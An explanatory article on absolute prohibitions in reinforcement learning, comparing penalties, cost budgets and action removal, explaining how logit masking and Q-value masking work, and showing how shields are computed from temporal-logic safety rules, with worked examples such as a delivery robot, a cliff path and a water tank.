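# Shielding and action masking as absolute prohibitions in reinforcement learning, and whether they remove power-seeking incentives

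## What does it mean to forbid an action absolutely in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. Engineers use it for robots, vehicles, game-playing programs and the later stages of training language models. Some mistakes are too harmful for the agent to learn from by making them, and a badly chosen reward can encourage mistakes, so designers often want to rule out certain actions altogether. An action mask does this by setting the probability of a forbidden action to zero. Engineers compute a shield in advance from a formal safety rule, and it removes or replaces unsafe actions at each step. A safety filter, common in the control of continuous motion, changes the agent's proposed action only as much as safety requires.

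AI safety researchers separately study power-seeking, the tendency of agents with very different goals to move towards states that keep many options open. Prohibitions are relevant to power-seeking because a prohibition removes some of the agent's options and leaves the rest.

### A robot in five rooms

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. For example, a robot might have to carry a parcel from a storeroom to an office. The storeroom has two doors. One opens into a laboratory, which adjoins the office. The other opens into a corridor, which leads to the office through a hall.

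Each room is a state of the MDP, and the doors out of a room are the actions available there. Transition probabilities give, for each state and action, the chance of arriving in each next state. Every door in this building works, so these chances are all 0 or 1. If a door jammed one time in ten, the robot would stay where it was with probability 0.1. The process is called "Markov" because what happens next depends only on the current room and the chosen door, not on how the robot got there. After each move the robot receives a reward, here 10 for bringing the parcel to the office and 0 for anything else.

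The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The return is the discounted total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, the laboratory route delivers on the second move and has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The corridor route takes one more move, so its return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. In this building, the optimal policy goes through the laboratory.

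The robot starts without a map and has to find this out. Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate the return that follows each action in each state and favour the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, so actions followed by high returns become more probable.

Now suppose that an experiment is running in the laboratory and the robot must not go in.

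### Penalty, budget and removal

The designer could give the robot a penalty of 5 for entering the laboratory. That route then has a return of 9 − 5 = 4, against 8.1 for the corridor, so the optimal policy takes the corridor. But if the parcel is worth 100, the laboratory route returns 90 − 5 = 85 and the corridor 81, and the robot goes through the laboratory again. In general, for a parcel worth R and a penalty c, the laboratory route has the higher return whenever 0.09R is greater than c, so for any fixed penalty, a valuable enough parcel makes the laboratory route optimal.

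Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same complaint about penalties in deep learning generally. A penalty coefficient sets how much gain on the task can offset a violation of the requirement, whereas a constraint states the level the requirement must reach. Under a penalty, a language model meant to produce no unsafe responses may produce a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, although nobody specified that trade. They add that constraints make developers more accountable, because raising a stated limit visibly relaxes the rule, whereas lowering a coefficient also relaxes it but can be described as tuning.

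The designer could instead track violations separately from reward. Suppose each entry into the laboratory has a cost of 1, and the expected total cost per delivery must stay at or below 0.1. This makes the problem a constrained MDP. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists the limit on expected cumulative cost among the most popular formulations in the field. The optimal policy now takes the laboratory route in one delivery out of ten, for an expected return of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 8.19. If the parcel's value rises to 100, the frequency stays at one in ten. A large reward therefore cannot make the robot exceed the limit, but even a tiny advantage for the laboratory route makes it optimal to use every permitted entry. The limit also applies only to an average. A robot that enters once in every tenth delivery has the same average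 as one that enters ten times in every hundredth delivery (leaving discounting aside).

A penalty is a clumsy way to get this result. With the parcel worth 10, every delivery goes through the laboratory if the penalty is below 0.9, and none does if it is above 0.9. At exactly 0.9 the two routes tie, and the one-in-ten mixture scores no better than any other. Ramirez and his co-authors give an example in which even a tie doesn't help. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising cos x + c sin x. For any c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1 it is at 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. At c = 1 the two ends tie. The penalised curve bulges upwards for every c, so its lowest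 points are always at the ends and never at arcsin ε, which lies between them.

Unlike either of these, removal deletes the laboratory door from the robot's list of actions, which leaves a restricted MDP. The optimal policy is now the best of the policies that never use that door. Its return is 8.1, or 81 for the more valuable parcel. Even a parcel worth a million would not change the route, because the policies that use the door are no longer available. In the scheme of Wachi and colleagues, removal corresponds to a constraint that must hold with probability 1 at every step.

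| Device | Optimal behaviour, parcel worth 10 | Optimal behaviour, parcel worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 per entry | Corridor every time | Laboratory every time |
| Budget of 0.1 expected entries | Laboratory in one delivery out of ten | Laboratory in one delivery out of ten |
| Removal of the door | Corridor every time | Corridor every time |

However, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that when rewards are bounded and the dynamics are deterministic, some finite penalty on failure makes the optimal controller both safe and as good as the best safe controller, and so does every larger penalty. In the example, if no parcel is ever worth more than 100, any penalty above 9 keeps the robot out of the laboratory. A large enough penalty can be chosen once the maximum reward is known, but rewards that can still grow may outweigh a penalty fixed in advance.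 Massiani and colleagues concede that it is often impossible to compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and that an arbitrarily large one can lead to poor exploration or make the problem numerically difficult. They also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods did better than constrained algorithms.

Their theorem, however, concerns the optimal controller, which an agent still in training does not yet have. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classes both penalties and constrained optimisation as soft constraints, because under either the agent can still try every action and may well be unsafe early in training. Removal also differs from a budget of zero during training. In theory the two allow the same behaviour, since costs cannot be negative and an average of zero therefore rules out even an occasional entry. In practice a robot learning to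 meet a zero budget will probably enter the laboratory a few times before it learns that doing so incurs a cost, whereas a robot without the door never enters.

Removing actions requires knowledge of the environment. Krasowski and colleagues stress that hard guarantees need a model that covers everything relevant to safety. That model is trivial for "do not use this door", while for "do not spoil the experiment" the designer has to know every action that could spoil it, which might include rolling a heavy trolley down an adjacent corridor.

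### Side constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights are side constraints, which are limits on what a person may do in pursuit of any goal and which no gain can outweigh. He contrasted this with a view he called a "utilitarianism of rights", which treats respect for rights as a goal, so that the right thing to do is to keep the total number of violations as low as possible.

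The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates the difference with a case. W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can prevent it only by killing B. If the goal is to minimise killings, A should kill B. Nozick holds that A may not kill B, even though more people die as a result, because B is a separate person with his own life and not a resource for saving others.

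A mask has this structure. Suppose three other robots are about to enter the laboratory by mistake, and the delivery robot could stop them only by going in first to lock the far door. If its reward penalized each entry by any robot, it would go in, because one entry is better than three. With the door masked, it stays out. *Moral Goals vs. Side-Constraints* (2005), a blog post hostile to Nozick's position, describes a side constraint as simply excluding an option from consideration, which is very nearly how an engineer would explain a mask. The post then objects that if violations are so terrible, we should try to have as few of them as possible. Nozick's answer is that the constraint expresses the status of persons and is not meant to reduce the number of bad events. That answer does not apply to a laboratory door, but an engineer has a more practical one. An agent that may break a rule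 to prevent something worse has to judge correctly when something worse is coming, and designers tend to use absolute prohibitions where they do not trust that judgment.

Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, calls a constraint absolute if no amount of good could make it permissible to cross it, and moderate if some sufficient amount could. A moderate constraint can forbid a surgeon to kill one patient to save two, yet allow killing one innocent person to save a vast number. A penalty resembles a moderate constraint in its effects. With the penalty at 5, the threshold is a parcel worth about 56. Brink thinks that sensible moralities use moderate constraints, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even Nozick made a reservation for averting "catastrophic moral horror". A mask is stricter than Nozick's doctrine in this respect, because it has no such reservation unless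 somebody programs one in.

Unlike a moral prohibition, a mask gives the agent no reason to avoid an action. In an introduction to Nozick, the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) distinguishes two meanings of "I can't". I can't be in two places at once because it is impossible, and I can't murder Bob because it would be wrong, though I physically could. A masked action is one the agent can't take in the first sense. The robot can't enter the laboratory, but nothing in its reward marks the laboratory as bad, and nothing it learns from would lead it to stay out if the mask were removed.

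Designers can also try to supply the reasons for a prohibition. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built an agent that learns rules for deriving obligations from facts, using a judge's corrections. Its delivery robot has to cross a narrow bridge. A person on the bridge is a reason not to push past, a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot learns which reason takes priority when they conflict. Dargasz observes that if both were only rewards and penalties, the robot's choice would depend on which expected value was larger. Once the agent has used the reasons to infer which prohibition applies, a shield can still enforce it by removing the forbidden actions, while the rescue is left to ordinary training.

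### Where the prohibition sits

A designer can put the prohibition in three places. A mask inside the policy sets the forbidden action's probability to zero before the agent samples an action. A shield placed before the policy gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows that this amounts to giving the agent a new MDP without the unsafe actions. A shield or filter placed after the policy checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The replacement may be a random safe action, a fixed fallback, or the safe action closest to the original choice.

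A mask or a list of safe actions lets the agent's chosen action take effect, but an override can replace it, so the designer must decide what the agent should learn from a choice that never took effect. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The designer can punish the agent for the unsafe choice, though this doesn't guarantee that the choice disappears from the final policy. Or the designer can credit the unsafe choice with whatever reward the substitute earned. Suppose the robot picks the laboratory, the shield sends it down the corridor instead, and the delivery brings a return of 8.1. The robot then learns that picking the laboratory is worth 8.1, the same as picking the corridor, so it has no incentive to stop picking the laboratory. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training ends. An override has the large practical advantage that engineers can attach it to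 a finished policy, and it works even if the agent has no information about it.

With any of these placements, the robot still maximises the same return over the doors that remain. Suppose the storeroom also has a door to a closet that locks behind anything that enters, and no rule forbids either the closet or the corridor. In the closet, the robot can collect only the rewards there, while from the corridor it can still reach the hall and the office. This difference remains even with the laboratory door removed. Does an agent that never breaks a rule still have reason to gather options?

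## How does masking keep a policy from choosing a forbidden action?

A mask changes the scores from which a policy computes its action probabilities. In most policy-gradient systems, the policy is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs one score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Higher logits therefore get higher probabilities, and the probabilities add up to 1. The program then draws an action at random with those probabilities.

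To mask an action, the program replaces the logit the network computed for it with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying the softmax. The computer rounds e raised to that power to zero, so the forbidden action has probability zero. The probabilities of the allowed actions then sum to one, in the same proportions as before.

Systems for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 already used masking when *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) analysed why it works. In the paper's example, a task ends after one step, and each of four actions earns a reward of 1. The network gives every action a logit of 1.0, and the agent samples the first action. A policy-gradient method then changes the logits in the direction that makes the sampled action more probable, in proportion to the return. Under a softmax, that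 direction is 1 − p for the sampled action's logit and −p for each of the other logits, where p is the probability of the action that the logit belongs to.

| | Action 1 (sampled) | Action 2 | Action 3 (forbidden) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit from the network | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
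| Gradient without mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient with mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The mask replaces the third action's logit with a constant, so changing the original logit no longer affects any probability. The gradient for that logit is therefore zero, which gives training no signal to adjust it.

Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked gradient is the true policy gradient of the masked policy. The policy gradient theorem, which guarantees that policy-gradient updates point towards a higher expected return, requires the action probabilities to be differentiable functions of the network's parameters. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, and the choice between them depends on the state, not the parameters. The masked policy therefore meets the condition, and the agent is doing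 ordinary policy-gradient learning on the restricted MDP.

This holds only if the program uses the masked probabilities both to sample actions and to compute the gradient. If it sampled from the masked policy but computed the gradient from the unmasked one, every update in the example would push the forbidden logit down by 0.25, whichever action the agent sampled. The direction of that push depends on the sign of the reward, so a reward of −1 would push the logit up instead. Huang and Ontañón also tested this "naive" version. It often earned high returns, but its policy changed far more abruptly from one update to the next.

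### Masking value estimates

Q-learning has no probabilities to set to zero. After each move it shifts its estimate Q(s, a) for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The masked version takes that maximum over the allowed actions only:

With masking, the Q-learning update takes its maximum only over the actions a′ allowed in the next state s′: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

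Here α is the learning rate. The agent also restricts itself to allowed actions when it picks its own move.

An agent can choose a worse path if the mask is applied only when it acts and not in the learning update. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. At a fork, the lower path leads safely to a reward of 2. The upper path leads to a second fork, where one branch reaches a reward of 3 through an unsafe state and the other reaches a reward of 1 safely. An agent trained without the mask values the upper path at 3 and takes it. At the second fork, the mask removes the unsafe branch, so the agent gets 1. If the mask is part of the update, the agent values the upper path at only 1, so it takes the lower path and gets 2.

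This matters for power-seeking because an agent masked only after training can head for a state to gain options that the mask will stop it from using there. Masking inside the update removes those options from the state's value. Results about optimal behaviour in the restricted MDP therefore apply to an agent trained with its mask, not to one masked afterwards.

### Masking the tokens of a language model

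For a language model, an action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Engineers who need output in a strict format, such as a programming language, mask every token that would break the format's rules. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses the masked and rescaled token distribution as the policy during reinforcement learning, as in the four-action example.

Rescaling one step at a time does not account for how likely each permitted token is to lead to a legal text. Suppose the grammar permits two first tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Without the mask, the model would complete a legal text 1% of the time after the first token and always after the second. The mask leaves the odds at 0.9 to 0.1, since both tokens can still lead to a legal text. Sampling whole texts and discarding the illegal ones would instead leave a set in which only about 8%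 start with the first token (0.009 against 0.1). Because *GrammarRL* rewards whole sequences, its training can correct some of these choices.

Listing the permitted moves in a prompt is not masking in this sense, because the model can still produce a move that isn't on the list. In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play chess with the allowed moves written into the prompt, a method they call "verbalized action masking". Any other answer ended the attempt with a fixed penalty. They note that this would amount to a hard mask only if the penalty were infinite.

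### Masks against penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalties in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earned a reward of 1 each time a worker picked up resources and each time it delivered them to base. An order had eight components, including the map square of the unit that should act, what it should do and in which direction. Most possible orders were invalid because the agent usually controlled only two units. A randomly chosen square held one of them one time in 8 on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

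Agents trained on four map sizes, with four random seeds each, for 500,000 steps. Some agents had a mask, and others received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for every invalid order. The agents trained with a mask were also tested without it. A return of 40 counted as solving the task.

| Map | Best return with any penalty | Return with mask | Return after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
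| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, which was 4×4, a penalty of 0.01 did as well as the mask but took longer. With the heaviest penalty, the agent learned to avoid invalid orders but earned nothing. On the larger maps, the penalised agents collected hardly anything. The mask covered only two of the action's eight components, the acting unit and the target of an attack, so the agent could still choose an impossible direction.

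These are small experiments from 2020 on a single easy task, and the penalised agents might have done better with more training. The pattern still makes sense, because a penalised agent learns about each invalid order only after trying it, and the number of invalid orders grows quickly with the size of the map.

Huang and Ontañón were fairly pleased with the results in the last column, because the agents still behaved usefully without their masks and did much better than the penalised agents on the larger maps. But on the 24×24 map, the agents without masks gave about 150 of at most 200 orders per episode to squares with no valid unit, a mistake that only wastes a turn in µRTS.

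### Valid action suppression

Besides slowing exploration, unmasked training suppresses valid actions that are rarely available, as Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor and then descend a staircase. In the corridor, "descend" does nothing, so training lowers its logit there. The network uses many of the same internal features to represent the corridor and the staircase, so the logit also falls at the staircase before the agent has ever been there. When the agent does arrive, it is very unlikely to try "descend".

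Their theorem covers policies in which the logit of action a in state s is φ(s)·w, where φ(s) is a list of features of the state and w a list of weights for that action. Let s* be the unvisited staircase. Each training step lowers the logit of "descend" at s* by

κ = η φ(s*) · E[π(a|s) |A(s, a)| φ(s)],

where η is the learning rate and the average E runs over the states the agent visits. A(s, a), the advantage, measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state, and here it is negative. Write K for the sum of these reductions over T steps. The changes to all the logits in a state add up to zero, so when some fall others must rise. It follows that the denominator of the softmax cannot shrink below its starting value, and with n actions that were equally probable at the start,

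π(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K) / n.

The theorem requires that the invalid action be strictly worse than the best valid one in every visited state, and that the features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, so that κ is positive. With 43 actions, the starting probability is about 0.023, and a K of 5.4 lowers the bound to 0.0001. The bound is exponential in K but not necessarily in the number of training steps, because κ contains π(a|s) and the reductions therefore get smaller as the action becomes rarer in the visited states.

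Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random, which stops any action's probability from reaching zero. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a lower bound on that probability of exp(−r/(β(1 − γ))), where r is the largest reward, β the size of the bonus and γ the discount factor. With the settings of their largest network (β = 0.002, γ = 0.999) and a largest reward of 1, the bound is e^(−500,000), which is too small to offer any practical protection.

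They tested the prediction in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Without a mask, the probability of descending while standing on a staircase dropped from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it remained between about 0.5 and 1. The final scores differed much less. After a billion frames, the largest network had a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, so suppression mostly slowed learning in this game.

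### What the network learns about a masked action

A masked action gets zero gradient, so no update lowers its score in the states where the mask applies. This prevents suppression, but it also means the agent learns nothing about why the action is forbidden.

The discarded logit still changes during training because the network shares parameters between states. Training in states where the action is allowed can raise its logit in states where it is forbidden. A delivery robot that learns in fifty rooms to take the door nearest the office may well end up with a high logit for a forbidden laboratory door it has never used. Zabounidis and colleagues observed a similar effect in Craftax. When the mask was lifted, their masked agent gave "descend" a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes the general limitation for language models: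 the guarantees concern "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers".

When Zabounidis and colleagues tested the masked Craftax agent without its mask, its return fell from 45.6 to −0.9. The game deducts 0.1 for each point of health lost, so an agent that achieved nothing and lost nine points of health would get about the same return. The µRTS agents had lost between a sixth and a little over half of their return. One likely reason is that only 12 to 19% of actions are valid in a typical Craftax state, so the mask had been excluding most actions.

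Their remedy is to teach the network which actions are valid. They add a small classifier for each action, which predicts from the network's internal features whether the action is currently allowed, and train it on the true mask. The training gives more weight to errors that would change the policy most. When the true mask is unavailable, the program masks every action that the classifiers rate as probably invalid. An agent trained this way scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with its own predicted mask, a drop of about 11%. Zabounidis and colleagues report a drop of 2%, but they compare the 43.2 with the 43.9 scored by an agent trained without a mask.

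The classifiers were right about 99% of the time, which is enough for a game but not for an absolute prohibition, because the laboratory door may be among the 1% they got wrong. The labels also mark only where an action is forbidden, so the network has learned nothing about the harm the action would do.

Rejecting an action after the agent has chosen it does not supply this information either. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) considers systems that reject a hazardous action, leaving the agent in the same state with a reward of 0. Q-learning then values the rejected action at γ times the value of the best action in that state. If the best action is worth 10 and γ is 0.99, the rejected one is worth 9.9, so the agent ranks it above many harmless actions. The paper adds a term to the training objective that pushes the value of every rejected action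 below that of every valid one. This speeds up learning, but the agent still learns the ranking from rejections rather than from experience of the hazard.

### Invalid actions and prohibited actions

Most of this research concerns actions that are invalid under the rules of a game. Commanding a unit that doesn't exist has no effect, so masking that action leaves the best achievable return unchanged. Using the laboratory door does have an effect, so masking it lowers the best achievable return.

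The distinction also matters when a mask fails. Each of the 150 invalid orders per episode in µRTS wasted a turn, but each prohibited action would be a violation. The suppression theorem also doesn't apply to a profitable prohibited action, because it assumes that the action is worse than some valid alternative. Without a mask or a penalty, ordinary training would make the robot more likely to use the laboratory door.

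In Craftax, Zabounidis and colleagues count an action as valid only if it is possible and safe, so their mask blocks impossible actions, such as walking into a wall, as well as possible but unsafe ones, such as walking into lava. The results for the whole mask therefore do not show how well an agent would cope if only the prohibitions on unsafe actions were lifted.

*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz et al., 2025) tests masks that block actions that are possible but that human expertise advises against. In one task, the agent could switch off a building's air conditioning three times a day to keep electricity use under a limit. Unmasked agents never succeeded, but agents whose mask allowed switching off only when the forecast load was high succeeded in every trial with perfect forecasts and in 34% with the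 noisiest ones. In a stock-ordering task, masks based on a standard rule of thumb lowered costs when lost sales were expensive. When lost sales were cheap, the rule was a poor guide, and under random delivery times the masks raised the average cost from 3.27 to 3.56 or 3.79. The agent could not learn that the rule was wrong because the mask kept it from trying anything else.

Somebody therefore has to supply a correct mask, and how they do so depends on the kind of action. For invalid actions, a programmer can copy the rules of the game. The Craftax mask does this with hand-written conditions such as "descend only from a ladder, and only after killing eight monsters on this floor". For prohibited actions, the designer has to judge consequences. Krasowski and colleagues require a function that checks each action against a model of the system. It may wrongly reject a safe action but must never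 approve an unsafe one. For masking, the function must also be fast enough to find a reasonably large set of safe actions at every step, because an agent with only one or two to choose from cannot learn properly.

Sometimes nobody can compute the mask in advance. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) give the example of building design, where checking a single change may take extensive simulation. They study agents that learn the mask by trying actions, under the favourable assumption that each attempt reveals an exact validity score and that the score is a linear function of d known features. An agent that never repeats an avoidable mistake then makes at most d invalid attempts. They also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm's losses grow at least in proportion to d. Careful planning can move some of the attempts to points where a failure does little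 harm. Learning by trial is acceptable when a mistake means a rejected drawing, but an agent that has to enter the laboratory to learn that entry is forbidden breaks the rule in the process.

Masking can fail even with a correct list of forbidden actions if the list leaves no action allowed in some state. In the example, the program would then replace all four logits with −100,000,000. Because the logits are equal, the softmax would give each forbidden action a probability of 0.25. To prevent this, the designer has to keep the agent out of such states, which means checking more than the next action.

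## How is a shield computed from a temporal-logic rule?

To keep a rule, an agent may have to act long before anything goes wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which has to brake well before the edge. Masking only the action "drive over the edge" comes too late, because by then the car may have no safe action left. Their method finds in advance every state from which the agent can still keep the rule forever, and the shield allows only actions that keep the agent in those states.

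The engineer supplies the rule and a rough model of how the environment responds to actions. Neither refers to the agent's reward or learning algorithm.

### From a rule to an automaton

The engineer writes the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences. LTL has the ordinary "and", "or" and "not", plus the operators G ("always"), X ("at the next step"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). "The robot never enters the laboratory" becomes G ¬laboratory, where ¬ means "not". "Whenever the alarm sounds, the robot is out of the hall at the next step" becomes G(alarm → X ¬hall).

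The construction works for safety rules. A rule is a safety rule if every breach happens after a finite number of steps and nothing the agent does later can repair it. For example, the robot breaks G ¬laboratory as soon as it enters the laboratory. F office ("the robot eventually reaches the office") is not a safety rule, because a robot that has wandered for a year might still arrive. It becomes a safety rule if the robot must arrive within twenty moves. Without a deadline, it is called a liveness property. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) write in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield can support a liveness property by blocking actions that would make success impossible, such as draining a drone's battery before it reaches its destination. Something else has to ensure that the drone goes there.

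Standard algorithms translate a safety rule into a safety automaton. The automaton has a finite set of states, some of which are error states, and a transition for each combination of observation and action. A sequence of events satisfies the rule if the automaton never reaches an error state.

For G ¬laboratory, the automaton needs only one state besides the error state. Rules about timing need more, because the current state has to encode whatever part of the past still matters. For example, a rule might require a valve, once switched, to keep its new setting for at least three seconds. Six states besides the error state are enough to record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been so for one second, two seconds, or three or more. Switching after one or two seconds leads to the error state.

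### A model of the environment

The second input is also an automaton, which describes what the agent may observe after each action. Alshiekh and colleagues call it an abstraction of the MDP. It contains no rewards or probabilities, and it can leave out everything irrelevant to the rule. In one of their experiments, a learning program steers a car using the car's exact position and heading, while the shield's only input is which side, if any, is within 60 pixels of a wall.

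The abstraction must allow every sequence of events that can happen in the real environment. It may also allow sequences that cannot happen, which makes the shield more cautious than necessary but not less safe. A small abstraction can therefore represent an environment with infinitely many states, or one that the engineer knows only approximately.

### The safety game

The next step combines the two automata into a game. Each state of the game pairs a state of the rule's automaton with a state of the abstraction. The agent plays against an imaginary opponent who controls everything else. In each turn, the opponent picks an observation that the abstraction allows, the agent picks an action, and both automata move to their next states. The agent loses if the rule's automaton ever reaches an error state. The real environment need not be hostile, but including an opponent ensures that the game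 covers every case the abstraction allows, however unlikely.

The winning region W is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing for ever, whatever the opponent does. A program finds it by deletion. For any set S of states, let Pre(S) be the states in which at least one action is certain to lead into S. The program starts with W₀, the set of all states that are not errors, and repeats

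Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ ∩ Pre(Wₖ)

until a round deletes nothing. Every round except the last deletes at least one state, so the process must stop. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a version that works backwards from the unsafe states and takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

The states that remain are exactly the winning region. In a state deleted in the first round, every action may lead to an error. In a state deleted in a later round, every action may lead to an error or to a state deleted earlier, so the opponent can force a breach from any deleted state. Each remaining state has an action that leads only to remaining states, so the agent can stay among them forever.

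The shield is then easy to read off. If g is the current state of the game, l the current observation and δ(g, l, a) the state that follows action a, the allowed actions are

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

### A cliff with six states

Suppose a robot can drive forward or back along a path of five squares that ends in a drop, the sixth state. Squares 4 and 5 are icy, so the robot may slide forward when it tries to reverse there. A wall behind square 1 stops it from going further back.

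| Square | Forward leads to | Back leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 (icy) | 5 | 3 or 5 |
| 5 (icy) | The drop | 4 or the drop |

The rule is G ¬drop. Its automaton has a single state besides the error state, so the game has one state for each square and one for the drop. (The table merges the robot's move and the opponent's reply into one step.)

The program starts with W₀ = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. In square 5, going forward leads to the drop and reversing may do so too, so the first round deletes square 5. In square 4, both actions may now lead to a deleted square, so the second round deletes square 4. In square 3, reversing leads to square 2, which is still in the set, and the robot can also stay within the set from squares 1 and 2, so the third round deletes nothing and W = {1, 2, 3}.

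The shield allows both actions in squares 1 and 2, and only "back" in square 3. The rule covers only the drop, but the shield also keeps the robot off both icy squares. Masking only the action that is certain to break the rule, going forward from square 5, would let the robot drive onto the ice, where it could slide over the edge while reversing. Masking both actions in square 5 would produce an empty mask, leaving the robot with no allowed action.

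Because the game ignores probabilities, the result would be the same even if the wheels slipped only once in a million attempts. If the robot's parcel lay in square 4, no shielded policy could fetch it. Könighofer, Bloem and their co-authors accept that this worst-case view may be too conservative. Some work, including *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), studies shields that instead limit the probability of a breach.

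### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres of water flow in per second. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, whether the valve is open or closed. The agent controls the valve and tries to minimise energy use, which depends on the water level in a way the agent has to learn.

The rule has four parts. The first two, G(level > 0) and G(level < 100), keep the tank from running dry or overflowing. The third limits wear on the valve:

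G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. The fourth part is the same with "open" and "closed" swapped. The game built from this rule and a model of the flows has 602 states, most of them winning.

The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres a second flow in and nothing flows out, which adds 6 litres. Starting from 93, the level reaches 99, just within the limit, but starting from 94 it reaches 100. Similarly, the tank can lose 3 litres before a closed valve can open again, so the agent may close the valve at level 4 but not at 3.

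A mask that checked only the level one second ahead would allow the agent to open the valve at level 97, because the level a second later is at most 99. The agent would then have no safe action, since leaving the valve open might make the tank overflow and closing it would break the three-second rule. Each requirement is easy to meet on its own, but finding the states where they conflict requires solving the game.

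### Lists and replacements

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield preemptive if it gives the agent a list of safe actions, and post-posed if it replaces an unsafe choice. Both use the same winning region. The basic post-posed shield uses an arbitrary but fixed substitute for each situation. In a refined version, the agent ranks several actions and the shield carries out the first safe one. If the agent ranks three actions and all are unsafe, the shield picks a safe fourth, and the agent can update its estimates for all four from one step.

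The choice between preemptive and post-posed shields depends partly on convenience. A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, and several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm but may slow exploration, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

The shield and the environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy on ordinary MDPs also does so on this one, under two conditions given by Alshiekh and colleagues. First, the shield must choose any substitute action by a fixed rule or probability distribution. Second, the agent must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the water tank at level 50, for example, whether the agent may open the valve depends on how long the valve has been closed. An agent that sees only the level could not tell why the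 same choice sometimes works and sometimes does not. The second condition is unnecessary for the cliff, where the robot's square alone determines the allowed actions.

### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent using their shields never breaks the rule and always has at least one action available. The agent starts in the winning region, and the shield allows only actions that keep it there. Every state in the region has at least one such action for each possible observation. The proof holds for any policy, including the random behaviour of an agent that has just begun to learn.

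They also prove minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. If the shield blocks an action, the opponent can force a breach after that action using only events that the abstraction allows, and because the rule is a safety rule, the breach comes after finitely many steps. An environment in which every event allowed by the abstraction has positive probability is consistent with the engineer's model and with everything the agent has observed so far. In that environment, the blocked action would bring some chance of a breach whatever the agent did afterwards, so a correct shield has to block it.

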